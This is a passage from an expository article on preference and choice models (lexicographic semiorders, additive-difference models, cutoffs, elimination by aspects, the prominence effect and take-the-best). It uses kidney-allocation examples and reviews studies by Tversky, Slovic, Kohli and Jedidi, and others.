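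Birnbaum reports four further studies in which people systematically violated the first prediction, most people violated the other two, and few gave answers that fitted any lexicographic semiorder. This is strong evidence against such rules for gambles but weaker evidence about patients. A probability changes how much a prize is worth, so the two naturally interact, but a year of waiting doesn't change the value of a year of life in the same obvious way.

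### Cycles from a rule that trades

Even a clear cycle would not prove that someone refuses to trade attributes. Tversky also described an additive-difference model, in which the chooser compares the options one attribute at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. Option x beats y when

φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + ... + φ_d(u_d(x_d) − u_d(y_d)) > 0.

Here each u gives the value of a level, and each φ gives the importance of a difference between two values. Reversing a difference changes the sign of its importance but not the size.

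If every φ is linear, this is an ordinary additive utility. Otherwise, small differences may count for disproportionately little. Suppose each year of waiting is worth one point, and a gap of g life years is worth 0.2 × g² points. Patient A's two extra years of waiting then outweigh B's three extra life years by 2 points to 1.8, and B beats C by the same margin. But C beats A, because C's six extra life years are worth 7.2 points and A's four extra years of waiting are worth only 4.

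This is the same cycle as under the threshold rule, but here the person still trades attributes against each other. If A had waited 10 years instead of 6, A would beat C by 8 points to 7.2. Under the threshold rule, A would lose to C however long A had waited. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the additive-difference model is always transitive only if every φ is linear. With two attributes, the φ functions may be curved, but they must be the same apart from a change of units. The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case of the model in which φ is zero below the threshold.

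Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a simplified version of this model to Tversky's data and six replications. They assumed the preference for the larger prize changes linearly with the number of steps between the gambles, and converted this preference to a probability with the logistic function. Cycles occur when the preference changes sign between one step and four. The model fitted most people well, including many whose majority choices formed cycles.

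The model predicts a gradual change from choosing by prize to choosing by probability, whereas a threshold rule predicts a sudden one. The change was gradual for Tversky's first participant. The table gives the share of choices for the larger prize, averaged over pairs whose gambles are the same number of steps apart. The last column illustrates a threshold between two and three steps with an error rate of 20%.

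| Steps apart | Observed | Additive-difference fit | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The 2024 paper compares the two explanations using Tversky's data and four replications. For about 20% of all participants, an additive-difference model that allowed violations of transitivity fitted significantly better than the threshold model. The researchers could make a prediction for only some participants, and one of the two models with a cycle fitted best for two thirds of them. Montgomery's 1977 study, one of the four replications, fully analysed only a selected group of participants, as Tversky had.

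Answers that fit a model with cycles can also fit a transitive one. According to Ranyard and colleagues, the answers of all 18 people in the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues were compatible with weak stochastic transitivity, but a model with cycles also fitted four of them well. The same data can therefore support either explanation, depending on whether the researcher treats variation in the answers as changes between rankings or as noise around a fixed way of comparing.

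### Using a threshold without showing a cycle

Some people seem to choose in cycles when the options are designed to produce them, but most don't. Difference thresholds may be more common than cycles, because a person can use a threshold and still choose transitively. In Tversky's set of five gambles, for example, neighbouring gambles differ in probability by about 0.04. A person who ignored differences in probability below 0.03 would rank all five by probability, and a person who ignored differences below 0.2 would rank them all by prize, so neither would choose in cycles.

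The kidney rule is just as hard to detect. If every patient would gain 10, 15 or 20 years, a five-year threshold has no effect and the choices follow a strict priority order. If all gains lie between 10 and 14 years, the person always chooses by waiting time.

Even when the levels allow a cycle, few sets of patients may produce one. Combining a gain of 10, 13 or 16 years with a wait of 2, 4 or 6 gives nine patients. If the larger gain breaks any tie in waiting, only one of the 84 possible sets of three patients forms a cycle, the original A, B and C. A survey of 12 of the 36 possible pairs, chosen at random, would have about a 3% chance of including all three pairs needed to reveal it.

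A weighted sum, life years gained plus twice the years waited, matches this person's choices on 35 of the 36 pairs. The exception is the choice between C and A, where the sum gives A 22 points and C 20. If the survey leaves out that pair, the sum fits every answer, even though the person is using a threshold.

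## Cutoffs: which fit an additive utility and which do not

A difference threshold applies to the gap between two patients, while a cutoff applies to one patient at a time. With a cutoff of five life years, gains of 4 and 6 years fall on opposite sides, while gains of 6 and 16 years fall on the same side despite the larger gap. People call both rules thresholds, and they also use the word for a requirement that an option meet several cutoffs at once. The three have different consequences for an additive utility.

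| Threshold | Example | What it can break | Does an additive utility fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step on one attribute | Any dependents, or none | Constant exchange rates | Yes, but not a linear one |
| Conjunctive requirement | At least 5 life years gained and at least 3 years waited | Preferential independence | No, though a score that isn't a sum can fit |
| Difference threshold | Ignore gaps of less than 5 life years | Transitivity | No, and no other score fits either, if the choices form a cycle |

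### A step on one attribute

Suppose a person gives 0.2 points for each year of waiting and 0.5 points for having at least one dependent. The first dependent then counts as much as two and a half years of waiting, and further dependents add nothing.

No linear utility fits this person. Among patients with equal life years, the person prefers one dependent and a 4-year wait to no dependents and a 6-year wait. In a linear utility, this requires the weight on dependents to be more than twice the weight on waiting. But the person also prefers one dependent and a 5-year wait to two dependents and a 4-year wait, which requires the weight on dependents to be smaller than the weight on waiting. Both conditions can hold only if waiting counts against a patient.

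An additive utility can easily represent this cutoff, because the step is the term for dependents. If two patients have the same number of dependents, the term cancels, as any other term would. Cousins and colleagues prove that if the choice probabilities meet four conditions, choices follow a sum of this kind, in which each attribute's function can have any shape. The most important condition is that the effect of changing two attributes together can be calculated from the effects of changing each alone.

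An additive utility can sometimes represent even a cutoff that no other attribute can make up for. Suppose patients who would gain at least five life years always come before those who would not, and waiting time and dependents count only between patients on the same side of the cutoff. This is a priority order whose top attribute has two levels. If waits run from 0 to 20 years and dependents from 0 to 4, weights of 0.2 per year and 0.1 per dependent add at most 4.4 points, so adding 5 points for reaching the cutoff reproduces the rule.

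A person can also use several steps and sort life years into bands, such as 10 to 14 and 15 to 19, with gains in the same band counting as ties. This resembles a difference threshold of five years, except that the ties are transitive. If 10 ties with 13 and 13 ties with 14, all three are in the same band, so 10 also ties with 14. Ties under a difference threshold need not be transitive, which is how the cycles Tversky studied can arise. Bands avoid these cycles, but their boundaries are arbitrary, since 14 and 15 count as different while 10 and 14 do not.

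### Two requirements at once

Cutoffs become a problem for an additive utility when a patient must meet them on two attributes at once. Suppose a patient qualifies only if they would gain at least five life years and have waited at least three years. A patient who qualifies comes before one who doesn't. If both qualify, or neither does, the kidney goes to the patient with more dependents.

Patient D would gain 8 years and has no dependents. Patient E would gain 4 years and has two dependents. They have waited equally long.

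| Shared wait | Does D qualify? | Does E qualify? | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Yes | No | D |
| 1 year | No | No | E, who has more dependents |

Only a level that both patients share has changed, yet the choice has reversed. Write f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the terms for life years, waiting and dependents. The choice of D after a 4-year wait requires

f₁(8) + f₂(4) + f₃(0) > f₁(4) + f₂(4) + f₃(2).

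The waiting terms cancel, which leaves f₁(8) + f₃(0) > f₁(4) + f₃(2). In the choice of E after a 1-year wait, f₂(1) cancels in the same way, which leaves the opposite inequality. No additive utility can satisfy both, whatever its terms and weights.

The same reversal occurs when someone wants a flat with both a lift and a second bedroom, and takes the cheaper flat if both or neither qualify. When two flats each have a second bedroom and only the more expensive one has a lift, they choose the more expensive one. If neither flat has a second bedroom, they choose the cheaper one, regardless of which has a lift.

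These preferences are still transitive, and a single score can represent them, such as 100 points for every patient who qualifies plus one point for each dependent. Whether a patient gets the 100 points depends on life years and waiting jointly, so the points can't be split into a separate term for each attribute. A model with an interaction between the two attributes can represent the rule, and so can a neural network. Neither can represent a difference threshold that produces cycles, because no single score can represent cyclic preferences.

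One participant in the kidney data that Cousins and colleagues analysed may have had a preference with a similar structure. In the model fitted to this person's choices, the first dependent mattered much more than the second, so the effect of dependents was close to a step. But life years gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. A longer gain could therefore make up for heavier drinking, another attribute in the study, when neither patient had dependents, but not when both did. The evidence is thin, because this model predicted 78% of the person's held-out choices and a linear model predicted 76%.

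### Rules for accepting a single option

A conjunctive rule accepts an option only if it reaches the cutoff on every required attribute, while a disjunctive rule accepts an option that reaches the cutoff on at least one. Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, trace the study of both rules to H. M. Johnson in 1935. Robyn Dawes later wrote about them as ways of selecting people, and in 1970 Hillel Einhorn proposed a mathematical approximation of both for continuous attributes. Employers use such rules to screen job applicants, and banks use them to screen mortgage applications.

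Under Kohli and Jedidi's subset-conjunctive rule, an option is acceptable if it reaches the cutoff on at least t of m attributes. The rule is disjunctive when t = 1, conjunctive when t = m, and intermediate in strictness for values in between.

The disjunctive rule also violates preferential independence, but in the other direction. Suppose a patient qualifies by gaining at least five life years or by having waited at least three years, and dependents again break ties. If D and E have both waited one year, only D qualifies and gets the kidney. If both have waited four years, both qualify, and E gets the kidney for having more dependents.

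If people only accept or reject options one at a time, however, a sum is enough. Let x₁ be 1 if a patient reaches the cutoff for life years and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ do the same for waiting. Then the conjunctive rule accepts a patient exactly when

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.

The product gives the same results as the sum, since x₁ × x₂ ≥ 1 also holds only when both are 1. Kohli and Jedidi point out that a sum and an interaction are therefore indistinguishable in acceptances and rejections that contain little error. If the rule requires at least t of m attributes, the condition becomes x₁ + ... + x_m ≥ t.

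With more error, a sum and a subset-conjunctive rule can fit the same data equally well but predict different outcomes for new cases. Kohli and Jedidi fitted both kinds of model to 569 breast tumours, 212 of them malignant, described by seven characteristics of the cell nuclei. The best subset-conjunctive rule required at least two of the seven to meet their cutoffs, and it fitted almost exactly as well as a logistic regression with a weighted sum. But for a tumour with low values on two of the most predictive characteristics and high values on the other five, the regression gives a 0.16% probability of malignancy and the subset-conjunctive rule gives more than 50%. The data contained no such tumour, so they could not show which prediction was better.

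### From accepting to choosing

These rules don't always settle a pairwise comparison. If exactly one patient is acceptable, the person can choose that patient. If both or neither are acceptable, the person needs another way to decide, and the answers a program learns from depend on which method the person uses.

In the example from the beginning, patient A would gain 15 life years, has waited 2 years and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 10, has waited 6 and has 2 dependents. With cutoffs of 12 life years and 3 years of waiting, A fails on waiting and B fails on life years. A person who breaks ties by dependents chooses B. A person who relaxes the cutoffs may choose either, because lowering the waiting requirement to 2 years makes only A acceptable, and lowering the life-year requirement to 10 makes only B acceptable. That choice depends on which requirement the person is more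 willing to relax, which the cutoffs don't determine.

Cutoffs can relax in the well-known theory of choice that Simon (1955) proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He argued that people in complex situations show no sign of making the calculations that maximisation requires. They may also lack a common unit for comparing, for example, the salary, climate and prestige of two jobs. Simon proposed instead that a person sets an aspiration level for each attribute, examines options one after another, and takes the first that reaches every level. The levels rise if such options are easy to find and fall if they are hard to find. Researchers now call this satisficing. It combines a conjunctive rule with a rule for when to stop searching.

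Simon's main example is a person selling a house who would accept $15,000 or more. A rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. But Simon points out that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next. In an appendix, he calculates the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is. On any day, this price equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. A cutoff can thus come from ordinary maximisation when options arrive in sequence. If several offers above the acceptance price arrive on the same day, the seller in the appendix takes the highest.

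A pairwise survey resembles that last case, because it shows both options at once. Someone who satisfices anyway, reading from left to right, would choose the left-hand patient whenever both are acceptable. Swapping the two patients would then change the choice, which violates another of the four conditions that Cousins and colleagues use, that the order of presentation make no difference. If the survey randomizes which patient is on the left, this person will choose each of two acceptable patients about half the time, and the program will assign them equal scores, even if one patient would gain 20 years and the other 6.

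A person who tosses a coin produces the same even split. An additive utility doesn't fit in that case, even though no third attribute is left to cause a reversal. A patient who reaches both cutoffs beats one who reaches only the life-year cutoff, so reaching the waiting cutoff must add points. But two patients who both miss the life-year cutoff tie, even if only one of them has waited long enough.

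Uncertain cutoffs soften the conflict. Kohli and Jedidi let a person find each level of an attribute acceptable with some probability, independently of the other attributes. Under a conjunctive rule, the probability of accepting a patient is then the product of these probabilities. Suppose someone judges two patients separately in this way, and tosses a coin if both are acceptable or neither is. If p(x) is the probability of accepting x, then

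P(x over y) = 1/2 + (p(x) − p(y)) / 2.

The patient with the higher probability of acceptance wins more than half the time. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so as long as no probability is zero, an additive utility ranks the patients correctly, but it gets the strength of the preference wrong. Suppose one patient's life-year gain is acceptable with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.5. If their shared wait is acceptable with probability 0.8, their overall probabilities of acceptance are 0.72 and 0.40, and the first patient wins 66% of the time (50% plus half the difference). If the shared wait is acceptable with probability 0.1, the first patient wins only 52% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model with an additive utility predicts the same percentage in both cases, because the shared term cancels.

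Another way to complete the rule is to screen the options with cutoffs and then weigh those that remain. Kohli and Jedidi model consumers this way, and the approach makes sense for long lists. With only two options, screening either decides the choice or has no effect on it.

### Elimination by aspects

Tversky proposed a different use of cutoffs in 1972, in which the person applies them one at a time and in an order that varies from one occasion to the next. He called it elimination by aspects. An aspect is something that an option either has or lacks. It can be a feature, such as a lift, or a cutoff on an attribute, such as a gain of at least ten life years. An attribute with many levels enters through a series of cutoffs, as Batley and Daly (2006), in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models of choice*, point out. Each aspect has a positive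 weight, and the choice proceeds as follows:

1. List the aspects that at least one of the remaining options has but not all of them have.
2. Draw one of these aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Eliminate every option that lacks it.
4. Stop if one option is left, and otherwise return to the first step.

With two options, the first draw always ends the process. Aspects that both have, or both lack, never enter. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

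P(x over y) = v(x only) / (v(x only) + v(y only)),

where v(x only) is the total weight of the aspects that x has and y lacks, and v(y only) is the reverse. *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same formula for an earlier model by the psychologist Frank Restle.

Suppose the choice between patients A and B depends on three aspects: a gain of at least 12 years (weight 6), a wait of at least 5 years (weight 3), and having any dependents (weight 1). A has only the first, and B has only the other two. Under the formula, A gets the kidney with probability 6 / (6 + 3 + 1) = 0.6.

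The two patients share no aspects, and in that case the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Let V(x) be the total weight of all of x's aspects. Without shared aspects, v(x only) is V(x) and v(y only) is V(y). If we define the score u(x) as the natural logarithm of V(x), then

V(x) / (V(x) + V(y)) = 1 / (1 + V(y)/V(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

The scores for A and B are ln 6 = 1.79 and ln 4 = 1.39, and the gap of about 0.41 again gives 0.6.

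Shared aspects break this equivalence. Suppose a gain of at least 10 years has a weight of 6, a wait of at least 5 years has a weight of 6, having any dependents has a weight of 2, and a wait of at least 1 year has a weight of 1. Three new patients have these aspects:

| Patient | Life years gained | Years waited | Dependents | Weights of aspects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 12 | 0 | 1 | 6 (gain) + 2 (dependents) | 8 |
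| G | 12 | 2 | 0 | 6 (gain) + 1 (wait of 1 year) | 7 |
| H | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 (wait of 5 years) + 1 (wait of 1 year) | 7 |

G and H share the one-year wait, so the choice between them is 6 against 6, and each wins half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, they must then have equal scores, so F must beat each with the same probability. But F and H share nothing, so F beats H with probability 8/15, or 0.53. F and G share the long gain, which leaves 2 against 1, so F beats G with probability 0.67. The total weights differ by one point in both pairs, but that point has a larger effect against G because fewer aspects distinguish F from G.

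The lecture slides give an extreme case, a choice between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar. Only the dollar distinguishes the two options, so the person always chooses the trip that includes it. If Paris and Rome are equally attractive and each has a weight of 1,000, adding the dollar to Paris raises the probability of choosing it over Rome only from 0.5 to 1001/2001, or about 0.5002. A Bradley–Terry model with finite scores cannot produce a probability of exactly 1.

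Although elimination by aspects departs from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, it agrees with an additive utility about which option wins more often. Shared aspects add equally to V(x) and V(y), so v(x only) − v(y only) = V(x) − V(y), and the formula can be rewritten as

P(x over y) = 1/2 + (V(x) − V(y)) / (2 × (v(x only) + v(y only))).

The option with the larger total weight is therefore chosen more than half the time. If each aspect concerns a single attribute, that total is a sum of one step-shaped term per attribute, which is an additive utility. A person can make no trade-offs on any occasion and still, over many occasions, favour the same options as someone who adds up points. This also means that the majority choices between pairs can't form a cycle.

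Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, explain where the randomness could come from. They give each aspect a random utility, equal to the logarithm of its weight plus independent extreme value noise, and rank the aspects from highest to lowest utility. Applying that ranking as a strict priority order produces the same choice probabilities as elimination by aspects. On any one occasion, then, the person follows a lexicographic order over yes/no aspects, and only the order changes between occasions. Kohli and Jedidi quote Tversky's similar view that the choice at any given moment is deterministic.

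Tversky developed the model for larger sets, which may require more than one elimination. Debreu had given an example with two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. Someone torn between the composers should not become much less likely to choose Debussy when a second Beethoven recording is added. But if all three recordings have equal scores, the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to larger sets gives each a probability of one third.

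The three patients show the same effect. If F, G and H all need the one kidney, the weights of the four aspects add up to 15. With probability 6/15 the person draws the long gain, which eliminates H, and F then beats G two times out of three. With probability 6/15 the person draws the five-year wait, which leaves only H, and with probability 2/15 the person draws dependents, which leaves only F. With the remaining probability of 1/15 the person draws the one-year wait, which leaves G and H with equal chances. F therefore gets the kidney 40% of the time, G 17% and H 43%. H is the most likely choice, although F beats H more often than not when only those two are compared.

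## The dominant attribute, and why choosing favours it more than matching does

With only two options, elimination by aspects always ends when one aspect settles the choice. An attribute that decides a choice alone is the dominant attribute for that choice. For example, life years gained might be the dominant attribute in a choice between two patients.

A dominant attribute implies less than a strict priority order. We cannot infer from it what the person would do if both patients gained the same number of years, or whether waiting matters more to them than dependents. The person may even base their next choice on another attribute. But a dominant attribute implies more than a large weight, because a long enough wait could still outweigh an attribute with a large weight. A single choice cannot show whether an attribute was dominant or had a large weight.

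### Asking for the tie

Matching is another way to ask about a trade-off. The researcher leaves one number blank, and the participant fills in the value that would make the two options equally good (*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*).

Suppose neither patient has dependents. Patient A would gain 15 life years and has waited 2 years, patient B would gain 10 life years, and B's wait is left blank. Someone with the weights from the first example, 0.4 per life year and 0.2 per year waited, would fill in 12 years, which gives both patients 6.4 points. B's ten extra years of waiting then offset A's five extra life years, so one life year is worth two years of waiting. If the same weights govern the person's choices, someone later asked to choose between these two patients should pick each about half the time.

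*Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (Slovic, 1974 technical report; journal article 1975) tested this prediction. In the first experiment, 41 students filled in a missing number to make two baseball players equally valuable. One player had the better batting average, which most people consider more important, and the other had hit more home runs. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, the students ranked the two players along with two others. The player with the better average ranked above the home-run hitter both times for 22 students, and below him both times for 6. If the students had chosen at random, each number would have been about 10.

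In the second experiment, 101 students matched ten pairs of options and then chose between them. They also divided 100 points between the two attributes to show how important each was. On average, 78% of choices went to the option that was better on the attribute the student considered more important. The table gives five of the pairs.

| Pair | Attributes | Average points for the more important attribute | Chose the option better on it |
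|---|---|---|---|
| Gift packages | Cash, value of coupon book | 73 | 88% |
| Baseball teams | Wins against the first-place team, wins against the last-place team | 71 | 85% |
| College applicants | Motivation, English | 61 | 81% |
| Television commercials | Number per hour, minutes per hour | 68 | 68% |
| Athletes | Chin-ups, sit-ups | 58 | 64% |

Across all ten pairs, the more important attribute received about 65 points. If students had picked the deciding attribute at random in proportion to these points, the more important one would have decided about 65% of choices, but it decided 78%. When they chose again a week later, 80% of their answers were the same.

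### Breaking ties or changing weights

A modest explanation for these results is that people might weigh the attributes the same way in both tasks and use the more important one only to break ties. Slovic left open the possibility that people turn to an easily justified attribute only when nothing else leads to a decision.

A problem about road deaths tests that explanation with options that are not tied. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) describes two safety programmes for a country with about 600 road deaths a year. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of the people asked to choose picked X. Other people saw the same problem without the cost of X and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally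 good. Only about 4% gave a figure above $55 million, which implies that they would prefer X at $55 million.

Programme X prevents 70 more deaths than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional death prevented. Most choosers were willing to pay that much, but the matching answers imply that almost nobody was.

The gap also appears in *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis*, which used a similar problem with costs in pounds. Some participants were assigned a role in the treasury or the health department. In the control group, which had no role, 47% chose the more expensive programme, compared with a majority in the original study. Yet in the matching task, 98% of the control group considered that programme's £55 million cost too high. Only 31% of the treasury group chose the programme, significantly fewer than in the control group, which suggests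 that people's roles affect how much an attribute counts. The health role had no significant effect.

Breaking approximate ties might explain these gaps, though breaking exact ties cannot. Suppose a person would find A and B about equally deserving if B had waited anywhere from 8 to 17 years. Asked for one number, this person might say 12, near the middle of the range. In a choice, the same person might pick A for the extra life years unless B had waited more than 17 years. The choices would imply that five life years are worth fifteen years of waiting, a rate of three to one, although the matching answer implied two to one.

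### Weights that depend on the task

Tversky and colleagues proposed instead the prominence hypothesis, that people give the more important attribute, which they call the prominent one, more weight in choice than in matching. A person can justify choosing X without any arithmetic, by pointing out that it saves more lives, but to fill in a missing cost they have to decide how much money the extra lives are worth.

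The contingent weighting model expresses this as an additive utility whose weights depend on the task t, which is either choice or matching:

u_t(x) = α_t × f(x₁) + β_t × g(x₂)

The functions f and g convert levels of the two attributes into values and are the same in both tasks. If the first attribute is the more important one, the prominence hypothesis is

α_choice / β_choice > α_matching / β_matching.

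The model also predicts what happens when someone chooses between two options they have matched. Let F be the first option's advantage in value on the important attribute, and G the second option's advantage on the lesser one. Matching makes α_matching × F equal to β_matching × G, so G is F times the matching ratio. In a choice, the first option therefore leads by

β_choice × F × (α_choice / β_choice − α_matching / β_matching).

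If the ratios are equal, the lead is zero and the person is indifferent. If the ratio is higher in choice, the person favours the option that is better on the important attribute.

Suppose the person's weight on life years is 0.4 in matching but 0.6 in choice, while the weight on waiting is 0.2 in both. After the person fills in 12 years for B, A leads by 0.2 × 5 × (3 − 2) = 1.0 point in the choice, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. B would need to have waited 17 years to tie. The exchange rates are the same as in the approximate-tie example, so we can't tell from the two rates which explanation is correct.

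The model is still compensatory in both tasks. The important attribute becomes fully dominant only if the lesser one has zero weight in choice. People may not know which trade-offs they would accept. In one of Slovic's interviews, a participant chose a neater typist over a faster one and agreed that speed could not make up for quality. When the interviewer described a modest difference in quality and a considerable difference in speed, she said that it could.

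Changes in attribute weights may not explain every disagreement between tasks. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to rate how attractive gambles were and to state buying prices for them. The two tasks ranked the gambles differently, and contingent weighting did not fit the pattern of differences. They concluded that the task changes how people combine the attributes. For example, people might add the value of the prize and its probability when rating a gamble but multiply them when setting a price. The study did not compare choice with matching, so it challenges the general contingent weighting model more than the prominence hypothesis.

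### Choices between patients

More recent studies have used medical decisions. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, asked people to match two projects that would treat different groups of patients, for example by deciding that treating 150 adults was as good as treating 100 children. The Swedish study analysed matching answers from 940 people, 150 of whom made choices at least a month later. In the American study, 435 people completed both tasks in one session.

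The table covers people whose matching answers already gave extra value to patients in the favoured group. They had matched two projects as equally good, one that helped fewer patients from that group and one that helped more of the other patients. They then chose between the two projects.

| Favoured patients | Chose to help fewer of them, Sweden | Chose to help fewer of them, United States |
|---|---|---|
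| Children rather than adults | 73% | 83% |
| Existing rather than future patients | 74% | 82% |
| Patients from the participant's own country | 76% | 73% |
| Patients whose treatment had no risk of a deadly side effect | 59% | 59% |

One dilemma gave inconsistent results. In Sweden, 79% chose a project for patients who would certainly die without treatment over one for patients with some chance of surviving without it, but in the United States only 46% did.

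The results for men and women need a different interpretation. In matching, 88% of the Swedish participants and 95% of the Americans treated 100 women as equivalent to 100 men. When these people had to choose, 84% of the Swedes and 82% of the Americans chose the women. Someone who puts the number of patients first and uses sex only to break a tie would give both answers. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that people give the most socially acceptable answer each task allows. Matching lets them say that men and women are equally valuable, but a forced choice does not.

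The effect is even larger when patient safety competes with cost. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,217 Swedish adults about two cancer treatments. One cost 1 million kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. A second scenario involved treatments for spinal disc herniation, one of which paralysed 2% of patients. Participants later chose between the treatments at the costs they had filled in.

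| Group | Chose the safer cancer treatment | Chose the safer spinal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish public | 90% of 660 | 94% of 844 |
| Experts on health-care priorities | 81% of 107 | 86% of 113 |

The experts' shares were significantly lower than the public's but still far from 50%. Both scenarios offered a way to avoid all risk, and Persson and colleagues note that the effect might be weaker in a choice between risks of 1% and 2%.

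They also caution that these percentages show how common the effect is but not how strong. Suppose someone fills in 1.5 million kronor for the safer cancer treatment. The extra 500,000 removes a 1% risk of death, which implies a value of 50 million kronor per death avoided. If the person then reliably chooses the safer treatment at that price, we learn only that the value implied by choice is higher than 50 million. It could be 51 million, or the person might refuse to trade lives for money at all. Persson and colleagues suggest raising the cost until the person switches.

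### Is matching the biased task?

These comparisons show that matching and choice give different results, but not which task distorts people's preferences. Matching is the harder task. Erlandsson and colleagues acknowledge that it requires people to eliminate a preference instead of expressing one, and that some participants may have misunderstood it. In the Swedish public sample, Persson and colleagues excluded 46% of participants from the cancer analysis and 31% from the spinal analysis for not giving the safer treatment a higher cost. The researchers think most of these answers were protests against putting a price on health.

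A more specific worry is that people may anchor, starting from a number they can see and adjusting it too little. Suppose a person's true tie is at a 17-year wait for patient B, but they start from A's wait of 2 years and stop at 12. The completed pair would then favour A, and choosing A would be consistent with stable preferences. If A's life years were blank instead, the person would start from B's 10 years and might fill in too few, which would favour B.

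Anchoring should therefore push choices in opposite directions, depending on which attribute is blank. In the first two experiments, Slovic varied which number was missing across four groups, so this bias should at least partly cancel out. But Persson and colleagues always left the cost blank, and Erlandsson and colleagues always asked for the number of patients or their chance of survival. In those studies, anchoring would push choices toward the same options that the prominence hypothesis predicts.

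Slovic also tried two methods that did not ask people to fill in a missing number. In one, 14 smokers learned to draw curves through bundles of cigarettes and money that they valued equally. They did this by deciding which bundles they would accept in place of a reference bundle. Slovic excluded five of them because their curves depended heavily on the reference bundle. The other nine later chose between bundles on the same curve. Five showed a significant preference for the bundle with more money, and one for the bundle with more cigarettes.

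In the second method, which involved no matching, Slovic told 11 staff members at a research institute that one typist's advantage in quality exactly offset another's advantage in speed, and 10 chose the typist with better quality. He found the same preference in follow-up interviews with six more employees. Five chose quality even though the interviewer kept insisting that the typists were equal, and the sixth refused to choose and suggested tossing a coin. Biased matching cannot explain these answers, but they only show how people break ties, because the typists were equal by definition. Matching bias may still account for part of the gap in the later studies.

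### Two exchange rates from one person

Asking people to choose between two options can prompt them to use a priority rule, as well as record one they already use. A program trained only on a person's choices might estimate that a year of life is worth three years of waiting, while one trained on the same person's matching answers estimates that it is worth two. Suppose A would gain 15 life years and has waited 2, while B would gain 10 and has waited 14. With the matching weights, B wins by 6.8 points to 6.4. With the choice weights, A wins by 9.4 to 8.8. Collecting more choices would make the three-to-one estimate more precise but would not reveal this disagreement. Matching answers would reveal it, but not settle which rate better expresses what the person values.

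Forced choices between equal numbers of patients can also make a program overestimate how much people value one group over another. The Bradley–Terry model converts the 82% of Americans who chose 100 women over 100 men into a score gap of about 1.5 points. If the program has learned from other pairs that each additional patient treated is worth 0.05 points, it will treat 100 women as equivalent to 130 men, even though everyone in that 82% had said in the matching task that 100 women were equivalent to 100 men.

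## How often people use these rules

The prominence studies show that people lean towards the more important attribute when they choose, but not how many people ignore the other attributes completely. Psychologists have tested this most directly with take-the-best, the lexicographic rule for judgments of fact.

### A rule for judging facts

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed take-the-best as a model of how people answer questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants, using only what they remember. The rule has four steps:

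1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, recall the attribute that best predicts population, for example whether a city has a football team in the top league.
3. If you know that one city has this attribute and don't know the same of the other, choose the first city and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next best attribute, and guess if no attribute separates the cities.

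The best attribute is the one with the highest validity, which is the probability that it points to the right answer when two options differ on it. Suppose only one city has a team in each of 100 pairs, and that city is the larger one in 80 of them. The validity of having a team is then 0.8.

In computer simulations, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that take-the-best was at least as accurate as multiple regression, which weighs all the attributes. This result is not evidence that people use the rule.

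The results also apply only partly to preferences, because they come from questions of fact. Hamburg's size relative to Cologne's can be checked, so a person can learn from mistakes which attributes to trust. No such fact settles which patient should get a kidney, so there the order of the attributes depends on what the person values. Tests of take-the-best can show how readily people stop at one attribute and what makes them do so, but not how many people give life years strict priority over waiting time.

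### Paying for information

In *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, Bröder (2000) asked participants to act as stockbrokers and predict which of two companies' shares would be more profitable. Before each prediction they could buy up to four yes/no facts about the companies, such as whether each was well established. He classified about 65% of participants as users of take-the-best when the facts were expensive, but only about 15% when they were cheap or free. However, Newell and Shanks point out in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003) that Bröder had told participants how valid each attribute was and made them buy the facts in order of validity. Because participants had to start with the most valid fact, they had less reason to buy the others.

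Newell and Shanks let people buy the facts in any order for a penny each. Participants earned 5 pence for a correct prediction, except in one group, which earned 10 pence and so found the facts relatively cheap. In the first experiment, participants had to work out the validities during 60 practice rounds. In the second and third, the researchers told them which facts were more useful. In the third, they also removed chance from the outcomes, so that the company with the better facts always won.

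In the table, a person counts as a strict user of take-the-best if they bought the facts in order of validity, rated their usefulness in the same order, and bought an unnecessary fact in fewer than 20% of rounds. A fact was unnecessary if an earlier one had already distinguished between the companies.

| Experiment | People | Average share of rounds with an unnecessary purchase | Strict users |
|---|---|---|---|
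| 1, cheap facts | 8 | 64% | 0 |
| 1, expensive facts | 8 | 15% | 1 |
| 2, order of usefulness known | 12 | 44% | 4 |
| 3, order known and no chance | 24 | 25% | 11 |

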